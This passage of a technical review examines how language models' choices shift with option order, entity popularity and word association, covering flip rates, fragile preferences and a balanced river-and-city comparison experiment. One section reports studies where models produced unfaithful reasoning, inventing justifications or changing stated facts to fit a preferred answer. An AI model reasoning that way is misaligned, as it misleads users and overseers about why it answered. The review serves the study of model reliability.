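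The reversal product stopped 15.9% of questions from flipping, but the model settled on a wrong option for about 39% of those. Overall accuracy did not fall, and the model had already been wrong in all four versions of about two in five of the questions where it settled on a wrong option. In nine cases out of ten, it settled on the option it had already chosen most often. Someone may take a stable answer as a sign of knowledge when the model has only become consistently wrong.

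### Accurate models have little room to flip

A flipping question always produces at least one wrong answer, because the model chooses at least two different options and only one is right. With *N* questions and *K* versions of each, a model of accuracy *A* gives *NK*(1 − *A*) wrong answers in total. The number of flipping questions cannot exceed this, so

$$F \le K(1-A)$$

The limit is tighter still for a model that flips by always choosing the same letter, as Phi-3-mini did. With four options, each such question produces three wrong answers, so the limit is a third as large:

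| Accuracy, four options | Highest possible flip rate | Highest if every flip is "always the same letter" |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 40% | 13.3% |
| 95% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 4% | 1.3% |

A strong model can therefore look unbiased because the test is easy. Ok and colleagues divided each model's flip rate by the highest rate its accuracy allowed. On four-option tests where accuracy was above 75%, this ratio was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). The more accurate models flipped less, but their flip rates were about the same fraction of the highest rate possible for them.

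The limit explains only part of this pattern. On four-option tests, it doesn't restrict the flip rate when accuracy is below 75%, yet flips still became rarer in that range as accuracy rose (−0.88).

GPT-5's near-perfect scores on the law school admission test imply about 26 wrong answers across the original and shuffled orders combined. At most about 26 questions could therefore have switched between right and wrong, and five did. This suggests that order matters little even on questions that are hard for GPT-5, but 26 is a small sample.

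### Changes that cancel

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, because some go from wrong to right, others from right to wrong, and others from one wrong option to another. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, found a clear case of this in nine direct-decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing an answer. The models rated texts on graded scales, such as how toxic a comment is. The researchers put the options in two random orders, both different from the original.

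Depending on the model, only 58.1% to 78.0% of the texts received the same answer in both random orders. Yet the average accuracy in these orders differed from the accuracy in the original order by at most 0.95 points. On tasks with unordered categories, such as the topic of a question, at least 95.6% of the answers matched.

On the graded tasks, changes in answers can easily cancel out. Accuracy was only 22% to 29%, so many changes probably went from one wrong level to another. Neighbouring levels on a scale also mean nearly the same thing, so some of these changes may be minor.

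Changes can also cancel because a shuffle is random. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* reports that 25% to 30% of small models' answers switched between right and wrong after shuffling, about equally in both directions. A strongly biased model would produce the same balance, so the balance does not establish the paper's interpretation that the models were responding randomly and not by position. Equal scores before and after shuffling prove little for the same reason.

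A test that mixes good and poor options could also find almost no order effect in a model that strongly favours the first option when both are good and the second when both are poor. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found this kind of reversal in three models from 2024, which chose between job applicants' résumés and between paint colours for a child's room. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the first colour when both were suitable and the second when both were unsuitable. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, though each model switched at a different level of quality.

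### Asking the same question twice

A model can change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. Sampling is one reason, but small differences remain even when the program always picks the likeliest token, for example if it processes a different number of questions together. A flip rate based on one run per order counts this variation as an order effect.

Ok and colleagues checked for it in three closed OpenAI models, using 535 questions from MMLU. They compared two calls with the same order, two calls with different orders, and the flip rate over four rotations:

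| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders | Flip rate over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed than when it didn't. The flip rates in the last column are much higher, but four calls also have more chances to disagree than two. Suppose order has no effect, and the model gives one answer with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*. Then

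$$P(\text{two calls differ}) = 2p(1-p)$$

$$P(\text{four calls not all the same}) = 1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

The second probability is between 1.75 and 2 times the first. For GPT-6 Luna, ordinary variation alone would therefore produce a flip rate of roughly 29% to 34%, almost all of the 34.2% observed.

A fairer comparison uses the same number of calls with and without reordering. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) did this with a model that does not generate text. On cybersecurity questions, the answer changed across four identical calls for 9.2% of questions, and across four calls with the order rotated for 37.4%. On biology questions, the figures were 2.4% and 10.6%. In both tests, the rate of change with identical calls was about a quarter of the rate with rotation.

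The order of the questions hardly matters in other models. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) repeated a test of social bias with the questions shuffled, and only 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions changed. The noisiest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, changed up to 4.2% of its choices. Reversing the order of the options flipped 38% to 73% of answers from this model and others like it.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to tell order from noise without repeating any call. A model compares two candidates four times, using two differently worded prompts and both orders. Sometimes the votes split evenly because each prompt gives a different winner in each order. There are two ways for this to happen:

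- Both prompts follow the same position, for example by always choosing whichever candidate comes first.
- One prompt follows the first position and the other follows the second.

If order had no effect on the choices, both patterns would be equally common on average. For a Qwen model at temperature 0, the counts were 909 and 19, so nearly all of these ties came from a preference for a position.

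### Breaking ties or overriding preferences

A model that rates two options equally still has to choose one, and always choosing the first does little harm. It is more serious if the model rates one option higher but chooses the other because of its position. Swapping the options flips the answer in both cases, so a count of flips doesn't distinguish them.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that order effects are mostly a way to express indifference. They asked GPT-4o to choose between a sum of money and a car, in both orders:

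| Sum offered | Choice when money comes first | Choice when the car comes first |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

GPT-4o answered A in both orders only at $3,000, where the two options might be about equally attractive to it. Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a value to each of many possible outcomes and used these values to predict a model's other choices. The predictions were more accurate when the researchers averaged the model's answers over both orders, which counts a model that always answers A as choosing each option half the time.

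Neither result shows that the model is indifferent. Yin and colleagues give an invented example in which one option is worth 5 to a model, the other is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. The model picks whichever option comes first, although it prefers the one worth 5.1. Similarly, GPT-4o's answers at $3,000 show only that the difference in value is smaller than the effect of position. Averaging over both orders would improve the predictions whether or not the model is indifferent, because it also removes much of the effect of position from real preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found circular preferences even when the prompt and the order stayed fixed, so order is not the only source of inconsistency.

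Yin and colleagues use temperature to separate indifference from a weak preference. At temperature 0, a model that follows position chooses each option exactly half the time over the two orders, whatever it prefers. At temperature 1, its less likely answers also appear, and a hidden preference can show up in the totals. This gives three cases:

| Type | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders together |
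|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | Same option in both orders | That option more than half the time |
| Fragile preference | Same position in both orders | One option more than half the time |
| Indifference | Same position in both orders | Each option half the time |

The model in the invented example used to explain PriDe has a fragile preference. It favours Brazil over France by 2 to 1, but favours the letter A over B by 3 to 1. At temperature 0 it answers A in both orders, so it appears to have no preference between the countries. At temperature 1 it chooses Brazil 85.7% of the time when Brazil is at A and 40% when Brazil is at B, an average of about 63%. The model has some knowledge of the right answer, but at temperature 0 the order makes it answer wrongly when France is at A.

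The colour experiment covered 12 combinations of model and quality level. At temperature 0, the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every combination. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, whereas chance alone would produce about one at most. In a résumé comparison, a model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other.

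These results show that a model can follow position and still prefer one option. The hidden preferences may have been weak, since enough repetitions can make even a tiny difference statistically significant. The four other combinations could reflect real indifference or preferences too weak to detect.

If a model chooses by position only to express indifference, it should stop doing so when it can say that the options are equal. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to questions about their preferences, and the models did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. Forced choices can therefore hide a lot of neutrality, although "Depends" may mean that a question lacks detail rather than that the options are equal.

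Giving models a tie option does not reliably remove their preference for one position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had models compare two summaries of an article, with and without the option "Equal". In one version of the prompt, adding the option raised DeepSeek's share of verdicts for the first summary from 75.6% to 84.5%. In another, it raised GPT-4o-mini's share from 37.2% to 59.5%, so the model went from favoring the second summary to favoring the first. Indifference between the summaries does not by itself explain either change.

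In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between original machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw, shown in both orders. When a model chose correctly in only one order, another model checked whether the explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw. It did in 92.0% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so most of these correct choices were not lucky guesses. The result does not show whether the models missed the flaw in the other order or noticed it and ignored it.

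Phi-3-mini's answers about the radiator show a similar pattern on a factual question. In the three versions it got wrong, the correct answer, heat, still had a probability of 44%, 44% and 32%, and the option at A had almost all the rest. Electrical, solar and light got substantial probability only when listed at A, while heat got it in every position. The model favoured heat over each of the other options, but it favoured position A more strongly.

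The biosecurity audit suggests this is not an isolated case. Averaging the model's probabilities over four rotations raised its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions by 3.8 points, while averaging four identical calls raised it by 0.5. If order had only broken ties between equally likely answers, averaging over orders would have left those ties in place without such a gain, so at least some of the flips must have hidden a preference for the right answer.

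## An experiment that separates the three cues from knowledge

To measure the effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence together, an experiment has to separate each cue from the others and from the model's knowledge. Lehmann and colleagues, whose study appeared at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, did this by asking each model to compare two entities, such as the Danube and the Nile, and separately asking for the length of each river. They could then check whether the model's choice matched the lengths it gave or followed the cues.

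The comparisons covered ten attributes: the length of rivers, the height of mountains and buildings, the population of cities and countries, the capacity of stadiums, the enrolment of universities, the atomic number of chemical elements, the heat of chilli peppers and the social media followings of people. The researchers took the entities and their true values from Wikidata. They used up to 1,000 of the most viewed entities of each kind, though there were only 196 countries, 118 elements and 45 peppers.

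They sorted each list by value, cut it in half and paired every entity with a random one from each half, which produced a mix of close and easy comparisons. They turned each pair into 12 prompts, using three wordings to ask for the larger entity and three to ask for the smaller, each with the two entities in both orders. A thousand rivers therefore give about 24,000 questions.

Ten open models from 2024 and 2025 answered, always with their likeliest tokens and at first without any reasoning:

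- Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters
- OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 32 billion
- Qwen3 with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion
- Mistral with 7 and 24 billion

For the numbers, the researchers asked about each entity in three wordings and kept the answer in which the model had the most confidence.

### Three scores and one pair of rivers

Lehmann and colleagues scored every model in three ways:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model chooses the right entity.
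- Numerical accuracy is the share in which the model's two numbers put the entities in the right order, even if both numbers are wrong.
- Internal consistency is the share in which the model's choice agrees with the order of its own numbers.

The rivers Breg and Krka show how these come apart. The Breg is 49 km long and the Krka 73 km. When asked for the lengths, Qwen3 32B gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka. If the question is which river is shorter, there are two possible answers, and the table also shows what they would mean if the model had given the true lengths:

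| Numbers for Breg and Krka | Choice | Choice right? | Numbers in right order? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 76 km | Breg | Yes | No | No |
| 120 and 76 km | Krka | No | No | Yes |
| 49 and 73 km | Breg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 49 and 73 km | Krka | No | Yes | No |

The last row is the most interesting one, because there the model has the knowledge it needs and still chooses wrongly. Its share of all comparisons follows from the three scores. If *a* is pairwise accuracy, *n* numerical accuracy and *c* internal consistency, then

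$$P(\text{right numbers, wrong choice}) = \frac{(1-c) + (n-a)}{2}$$

A hypothetical model with a pairwise accuracy of 65%, a numerical accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 65% would give the right numbers but make the wrong choice in (35 + 15)/2 = 25% of comparisons. These would be most of its wrong choices, which total 35% of comparisons.

In the experiment, numerical accuracy was consistently and substantially higher than pairwise accuracy. The smallest models barely beat chance when they compared entities directly, though comparing the models' own numbers would have given better answers. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy did not always. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models but lower pairwise accuracy, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their errors.

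### Scoring the cues

To see what else the choices might follow, the researchers gave each comparison a value for each cue. Order needs no measurement. For popularity they used QRank, a ranking of Wikidata entities by page views. For co-occurrence they used word vectors from a collection called ConceptNet Numberbatch. They averaged the vectors of five words for a high value (for rivers: longest, largest, broadest, deep, big) and of five for a low value (shortest, smallest, shallow, narrow, tiny). An entity's score is the cosine between its own vector **e** and the difference of the two averages:

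$$\text{score}(e) = \cos(\mathbf{e},\; \mathbf{v}^{+} - \mathbf{v}^{-})$$

By this score, the Mystic River (113 km) is more strongly associated with length than the Bega River (256 km), so a model that relied on the association would wrongly choose the Mystic as the longer river.

Both cues are informative for most attributes. The more popular entity had the higher value in 68% of the country pairs and 61% of the river pairs. Even for social media followers, the person with more page views had more followers in only 58% of pairs. Chemical elements are the exception, at 24%, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the famous ones.

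### Sixteen cells of equal size

Suppose a model follows its own numbers and ignores fame, but its numbers are right more often when the famous river is the longer one. An ordinary test set would then make it look biased towards famous rivers. In this invented example the model is right in 90% of comparisons when its numbers are right and in 30% when they are wrong, whatever the rivers' fame:

| Famous river is longer? | Model's numbers | All pairs | Right answers | Balanced pairs | Right answers |
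|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 60 | 54 | 20 | 18 |
| Yes | Wrong | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| No | Right | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| No | Wrong | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |

Across all pairs, the model is right in 60 of 80 cases (75%) when the famous river is longer and in 24 of 40 (60%) when it isn't. In the balanced set, it is right in 24 of 40 cases either way, so the false effect of fame disappears.

Lehmann and colleagues applied this idea to four yes-or-no features at once:

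- **Popularity:** is the entity with the higher value also the more popular one?
- **Order:** does it come first in the prompt?
- **Co-occurrence:** is it the one more associated with words for a high value?
- **Own numbers:** do the model's numbers put the two entities in the right order?

Four such features give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or cells. For each wording, the researchers found the cell with the fewest comparisons and drew that many at random from every other cell. Each feature is then favourable in exactly half of the comparisons, independently of the others.

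The method discards a lot of data. For Qwen3 32B it kept 3,872 of 18,322 river comparisons but only 90 of 4,704 country comparisons, presumably because the model rarely gets the order of two populations wrong. Ninety is not a multiple of 16, so the cells for countries can't all have been the same size. In several models, the totals for peppers and elements aren't multiples of 16 either, so the balance is only approximate for those attributes. The totals for rivers, buildings, cities and universities are large and divide evenly.

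Balancing helps separate causes, but it also gives the sample far more questions that are hard for the model than an ordinary test would have. A model whose numbers are right in 80% of all comparisons has them right in only 50% of the balanced ones.

### What the risk ratios show

The researchers expressed the effect of each feature as a risk ratio, a measure from medical statistics. It is the accuracy when the feature is favourable, divided by the accuracy when it is not:

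$$RR = \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{favourable})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{unfavourable})}$$

In the unbalanced half of the table above, the risk ratio for popularity is 75/60 = 1.25. In the balanced half it is 60/60 = 1, which means no effect. The results for the ten models were:

| Feature | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order | Up to almost 2, in Qwen3 1.7B |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | Usually about 1.05 to 1.15 |
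| Own numbers | Growing with size, to about 1.5 in the largest models |

Order was the strongest of the three cues in every model. Qwen3 1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model tended to choose. In most small and mid-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. Models also tend to choose certain positions in multiple-choice tests, but this experiment had no option letters that could cause the effect.

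Risk ratios are hard to compare between models. A gain of 20 points is a ratio of 1.5 for a model that starts at 40% but 1.27 for one that starts at 75%. The order ratio also has a small upward bias, because its direction varies and the researchers reported the ratio or its inverse, whichever was larger. Chance variation can therefore raise the reported ratio above 1 but never lower it below 1.

The popularity ratio counts popularity as favourable whenever the longer river is the more famous one, even if the question asks for the shorter river. Favourable popularity therefore helps a model that infers length from fame in both kinds of question. It helps a model that always names the famous river when the question asks for the longer one, but hurts it when the question asks for the shorter one, so that model's ratio over both kinds would be close to 1. A ratio of 1.1 to 1.25 is evidence that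 models treat fame as a sign of size. The ratio is a poor measure of plain attraction to famous names, because the effects of that attraction largely cancel out across the two kinds of question.

### Predicting choices from the cues alone

In ordinary questions the cues act together, so the researchers also tested how well all three predict a model's choices. They fitted a logistic regression, an equation like the earlier one on mentions and area for France and Brazil:

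$$\log\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = b_0 + b_1\,p + b_2\,s$$

*p* records whether the first entity is the more popular one, *s* records whether it is the one more associated with a high value, and *b*₀ again captures any preference for the entity mentioned first or second. The equation includes neither the true values nor the numbers the model gives for the entities. The researchers fitted it separately for each model, wording and attribute, each time using four fifths of the data and predicting the remaining fifth. Because each wording has its own equation, popularity can count in favour of an entity when the question asks for the longer river and against it when the question asks for the shorter one.

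This equation predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. For larger models, the numbers predicted better, although the cues stayed competitive. The comparison slightly favours the cues, because the researchers fitted the equation to the choices but left the numbers unadjusted.

The equation's success with large models is also weaker evidence than it appears. If a model always answered correctly, one could still predict many of its answers from popularity, because popularity is correlated with the truth. The second column below gives this benchmark, calculated from how often the more popular entity had the higher value (or the lower value, for elements):

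| Attribute | Always-correct model, from popularity | Qwen3 32B, from the three cues | OLMo 2 7B, from the three cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| Buildings | 50% | 64% | 71% |
| Cities | 63% | 68% | 75% |
| Countries | 68% | 70% | 81% |
| Mountains | 56% | 64% | 65% |
| People | 58% | 60% | 80% |
| Peppers | 61% | 57% | 63% |
| Rivers | 61% | 65% | 67% |
| Stadiums | 65% | 69% | 62% |
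| Universities | 61% | 62% | 62% |
| Average | 62% | 65% | 70% |

The cues predict Qwen3 32B's choices only three percentage points more often than they would predict those of a model that made no mistakes, so most of their success is not evidence that Qwen3 32B relies on them. Buildings and mountains are the clearest exceptions. By contrast, OLMo 2 7B's choices between people matched the cues 80% of the time, compared with 58% for a model that made no mistakes.

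**Four cases.** Lehmann and colleagues then sorted every comparison by whether the choice agreed with the model's numbers and with the equation's prediction:

| Case | Agrees with numbers | Agrees with cues | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | The model used its numbers |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Either is possible |
| 3 | No | Yes | The model followed the cues |
| 4 | No | No | Unexplained, or noise |

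Case 3 was more common than case 1 in the smallest models and less common in larger ones. Models mostly chose correctly in case 1 and incorrectly in case 3. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were often in case 3, which explains why their numbers were good but their choices were poor.

Case 4 was rare, and the researchers take this to mean that numbers and cues explain the vast majority of choices. But random choices would also produce a high explained share. If the numbers and the cues favour the same entity in 60% of comparisons, a model that chose at random would disagree with both in half of those, or 30% of all comparisons, and the other 70% of its choices would count as explained. It would also look right in case 1 and wrong in case 3, only because its numbers are usually right. The low share of case 4 in large models is still meaningful because it is well below what random choices would give.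 Llama 3 1B had a notably high share, and many of its answers may be little more than noise.

The researchers repeated the case 2 prompts with the two names reversed. In the larger models, about half of the comparisons stayed in case 2. About 30% moved to case 1, where the model kept its choice although the equation now predicted the other entity. In smaller models such as Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo 2 7B, many moved to case 3, where the model switched to the other entity when the order changed. Many of these models' choices had therefore agreed with the numbers only because of the order of the names.

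### When larger models follow their numbers

Large models follow their numbers in some comparisons and the cues in others. To find out what distinguishes the two, Lehmann and colleagues compared case 1 with case 3 on several measures, including:

- The gap between the model's two numbers, on a logarithmic scale.
- The error of each number, as the distance from the true value divided by the average of the two. For Qwen3 32B this is 71/84.5 = 0.84 for the Breg and 3/74.5 = 0.04 for the Krka.
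- The spread of the three numbers that the model gave in response to the three wordings, as their standard deviation divided by their mean. Answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 have a spread of 0.41.

They measured each difference by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of the typical standard deviation within a group:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_3}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_3^2)/2}}$$

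For the gap between the numbers, *d* rose from about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models to about 0.79 in the 32-billion-parameter models. If both groups follow a normal distribution, a random comparison from case 1 has a larger gap than one from case 3 about 71% of the time in the large models, but only 51% in the small ones. Errors and spreads were larger in case 3, again most clearly in the largest models. The 32-billion-parameter models thus used their numbers more where these were reliable. The smallest models did not, and according to the paper's abstract, neither did models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

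The researchers conclude that larger models do better because they choose more wisely between two strategies, and suggest that this is a kind of metacognition. A simpler explanation that fits the same data is that a model adds up all its evidence with fixed weights, as in the regression on mentions and area. Suppose fame adds 0.5 to the famous river's score, and length adds twice the base-ten logarithm of the ratio between the lengths to the longer river's score. If the less famous river is ten times as long, length adds 2 and outweighs fame. If it is 1.2 times as long, length adds only 0.16, so the model picks the famous river. A small model that gives length a tenth of that weight would pick the famous river even at a ratio of ten, because length would add only 0.2.

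This model never chooses a strategy, yet it appears to rely on its numbers when the gap is large. The greater error in case 3 is also inconclusive, because a model that states a length badly but compares rivers using a better internal estimate will make a choice that conflicts with the number it stated. A test of the metacognitive interpretation would have to vary the reliability of the numbers while keeping the gap between them the same, but this analysis looked at each measure separately.

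### Letting the models reason first

A model that wrote down both numbers and then compared them would be perfectly consistent. The researchers tested how close reasoning brings the three Qwen3 models to that consistency. These models can either answer directly or think first, and each could write up to 1,024 tokens.

Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost as much. The share of case 1 rose by about 6 points and that of case 2 by about 5, while cases 3 and 4 became rarer. On the balanced set, the effects of all three cues became negligible in the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. In the 1.7-billion model, mention order had less influence than before but remained decisive, and the effects of popularity and co-occurrence hardly changed.

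Consistency still fell well short of 100%. The researchers read a sample of the reasoning texts and found several recurring patterns:

- The model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers that supported it.
- It recalled other numbers than the ones it gave when asked directly.
- It skipped the reasoning, or argued from something other than numbers.
- It ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

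Qwen3 32B's text about the Breg and the Krka shows more than one of these. It contains recalled lengths, about 70 km for the Krka and "maybe around 30" for the Breg, followed by doubt about whether they are the other way round. It also includes the argument that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that longer rivers can have more such features. The final answer, that the Breg is shorter, is correct.

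That answer counts as inconsistent because the researchers compared it with the lengths the model had given without thinking, 120 and 76 km. The same happened in the other two examples they published. Without thinking, Qwen3 8B rated the Dragon's Breath pepper at 1 million Scoville units and the Trinidad Scorpion Butch T at 1.4 million. When it reasoned, it recalled 2.5 million and 1.4 million, close to the true values, and correctly chose the Butch T as milder. Part of the remaining inconsistency therefore comes from reasoning that improves on the model's first numbers, rather than from a failure to use knowledge.

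A larger study supports the impression that some reasoning only justifies a choice. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash said that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also usually said that Salar de Arizaro is not south of the Ajay River, arguing that it means little to compare places on different continents this way. Other models gave a film two different release dates, depending on which date supported their answer.

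### Hidden causes of the popularity effect

A balanced set controls only for the properties its designers measured. This is not a problem for mention order, because the researchers reversed the order themselves. But they could not randomly assign popularity to rivers, so some other property of popular rivers may be responsible for the effect attributed to popularity.

Lehmann and colleagues estimated how strong such a hidden cause would have to be, using a statistic called the E-value. As *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, it is the minimum strength of association that a hidden factor would need in order to account for the whole effect:

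$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR-1)}$$

For a popularity risk ratio of 1.2, the E-value is 1.2 + √0.24 = 1.69. To explain the effect away, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 1.69 with both favourable popularity and right answers. The reported E-values for popularity and co-occurrence lie between about 1.1 and 1.6, which corresponds to risk ratios of 1.01 to 1.16. The strongest popularity effects in the paper have a risk ratio of 1.25, which should give an E-value of 1.81, so the reported effects and E-values do not quite match.

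One plausible hidden factor is the gap between the true values. If famous rivers tend to be longer, a famous river that is longer than an obscure one will tend to be much longer, while an obscure river that is longer than a famous one will tend to be only slightly longer. Comparisons where popularity favours the correct answer would then be easier even if the model had no preference for famous rivers. The balanced set controls for whether the model's numbers are in the right order, but not for how far apart the true values are.

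The regression by Chan and colleagues addresses this doubt because it includes the ratio between the true values. It also uses counts of mentions in the training text of OLMo 2 instead of page views. The researchers tried many other features, such as a country's population and economic output when the question was about area, but the best fit needed only frequency, order and the true value. Frequency therefore helped to predict the choices even when the regression included the ratio between the true values. Its importance varied greatly during training, though, so this does not confirm a particular effect size in finished models.

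The effect of order also varied considerably between attributes, so an average over ten attributes hides differences between them. At the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo 2 32B followed order in about 13% of the country pairs mentioned earlier, but in 37.5% of pairs of universities compared by student numbers.

### Imperfect measures of the cues

Co-occurrence had the weakest effect of the three cues, but it also had the weakest measure. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) built the Numberbatch vectors by combining two sets of word vectors learned from text with ConceptNet, a network of statements such as "a net is used for catching fish". They moved the vectors of connected words closer together, so the vectors no longer reflect text alone. ConceptNet also focuses on the meanings of common words, while this experiment compares only named entities. And each written form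 normally has one vector, even if it has several meanings.

Such noise makes an effect look smaller. Suppose a truly favourable association raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, a risk ratio of 1.3. If the vectors give the wrong direction for 30% of pairs, the measured accuracies are 54.5% and 60.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.11. A measured ratio of 1.05 to 1.15 could therefore reflect either a weak effect or a moderate one measured poorly. The popularity measure has the same problem to a lesser degree, since page views only loosely follow how often a name appears in training text. The experiment therefore does not establish that popularity matters more than co-occurrence, although its finding that order matters most is secure for these models.

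### Do the stated numbers show what a model knows?

The argument that models ignore their knowledge depends on their numerical answers, and the procedure for selecting those answers is generous. For each entity, the researchers kept only the most confident of three answers, whereas they counted all 12 comparison prompts separately. When a reply contained several numbers, they kept the one closest to the true value. They did this because replies sometimes also included a year ("In 2023, ..."), but using the right answer to select the model's answer can only raise numerical accuracy. They do not report how often replies contained several numbers, though the instruction to answer as briefly as possible probably kept such replies uncommon.

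The numbers the models gave also changed with the wording, more so in small models. A single number from a small model is a rough guide to what it has learned, and some choices that seem to contradict its knowledge may contradict only one of several numbers it could have given.

A separate experiment supports the main finding using a different procedure. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) first removed every person whose birth year Llama 3 8B did not know. They then asked the model whether one remaining person was born before another. It should have been right every time, but its accuracy was between 50% and 76%, depending on the wording of the question. They counted only exact matches with the expected "yes" or "no", so some errors may be correct answers in the wrong form.

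The same study tested whether the model uses its stored birth years at all. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked the year, and pushed the activity for the second person along it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state at the person's name, *v* is the direction and α sets the size of the push. Pushing *h* along *v* changed the answers more often than pushing it in a random direction, for birth years in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and for years of death in Llama 3. The difference was small for the latitude of places. The measure counted every changed answer, even those that did not fit a later birth year, so it may overstate how consistently the models compare years. The result is still causal evidence that models of this size make some use of stored numbers, even though the cues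 often outweigh them.

A model can also represent the result of a comparison internally without stating it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) put two numbers in the prompt in different notations, such as "5.7 × 10² or 580". A simple classifier applied to the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B identified the larger number in 94.8% of cases, but the model's own answers were right in only 55.1%. For OLMo 2 7B, the figures were 93.5% and 53.4%. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models were always right. This helps to explain why reasoning works as well as it does, because comparing two lengths is easy once a model has written both in kilometres.

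### Other influences, and other models

Popularity, association and a remembered population would each give a city a fixed score, as would their sum, so choices based on them should form a single ranking, apart from noise and the effect of order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this with 50 American cities, using a statistical model that allowed for several rankings. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B and nearly enough for Qwen 3.6 35B, but OLMo 3 7B required the equivalent of almost five. Something beyond the three cues and a fixed set of numbers therefore affects the choices of some language models. This doesn't conflict with the low share of case 4, since a choice can agree with the cues or the numbers for an unrelated reason.

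All ten models in the main experiment were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence on larger ones comes from Arcuschin and colleagues, who put 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions to 15 models, most of them commercial, and asked them to reason step by step. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much less accurate on one version than on the other, in the direction of a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question:

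| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek R1, a thinking model | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a thinking model | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and the thinking models among them were almost free of the problem. But the strict criteria leave out milder effects, and a bias towards answering "yes" or "no" is a different cue from a name's position in the question. The study also did not balance popularity or include questions about the underlying numbers, so it cannot show whether commercial models still treat fame as a sign of size when they answer directly.

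## When a right answer is not knowledge

A language model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" is right, but it may have inferred the country from her Swedish-sounding name without having any information about her. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to argue that researchers too readily treat a correct completion as a recalled fact. Researchers can check a model's comparison of two rivers against the lengths it gives separately, but they can't check a birthplace this way and need other tests.

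### What a test of knowledge must rule out

Many studies count a fact as known if the model correctly completes one sentence about it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared this practice with five definitions from philosophy and asked what each would mean for a language model:

| Philosopher | What knowledge is | What one could test in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sartwell | A true belief that fits with one's other beliefs | Answers to rewordings and to everything that follows from the fact |
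| Nozick | A true belief with a justification | Whether one can trace the answer to a source or a line of reasoning |
| Williamson | Something basic that other concepts cannot define | Whether the network has a separate store of facts |
| Zagzebski | A true belief that comes from aiming at the truth | Whether the network recalls or guesses |
| Austin | A belief that leads to correct predictions | Answers to related facts that matter for the task |

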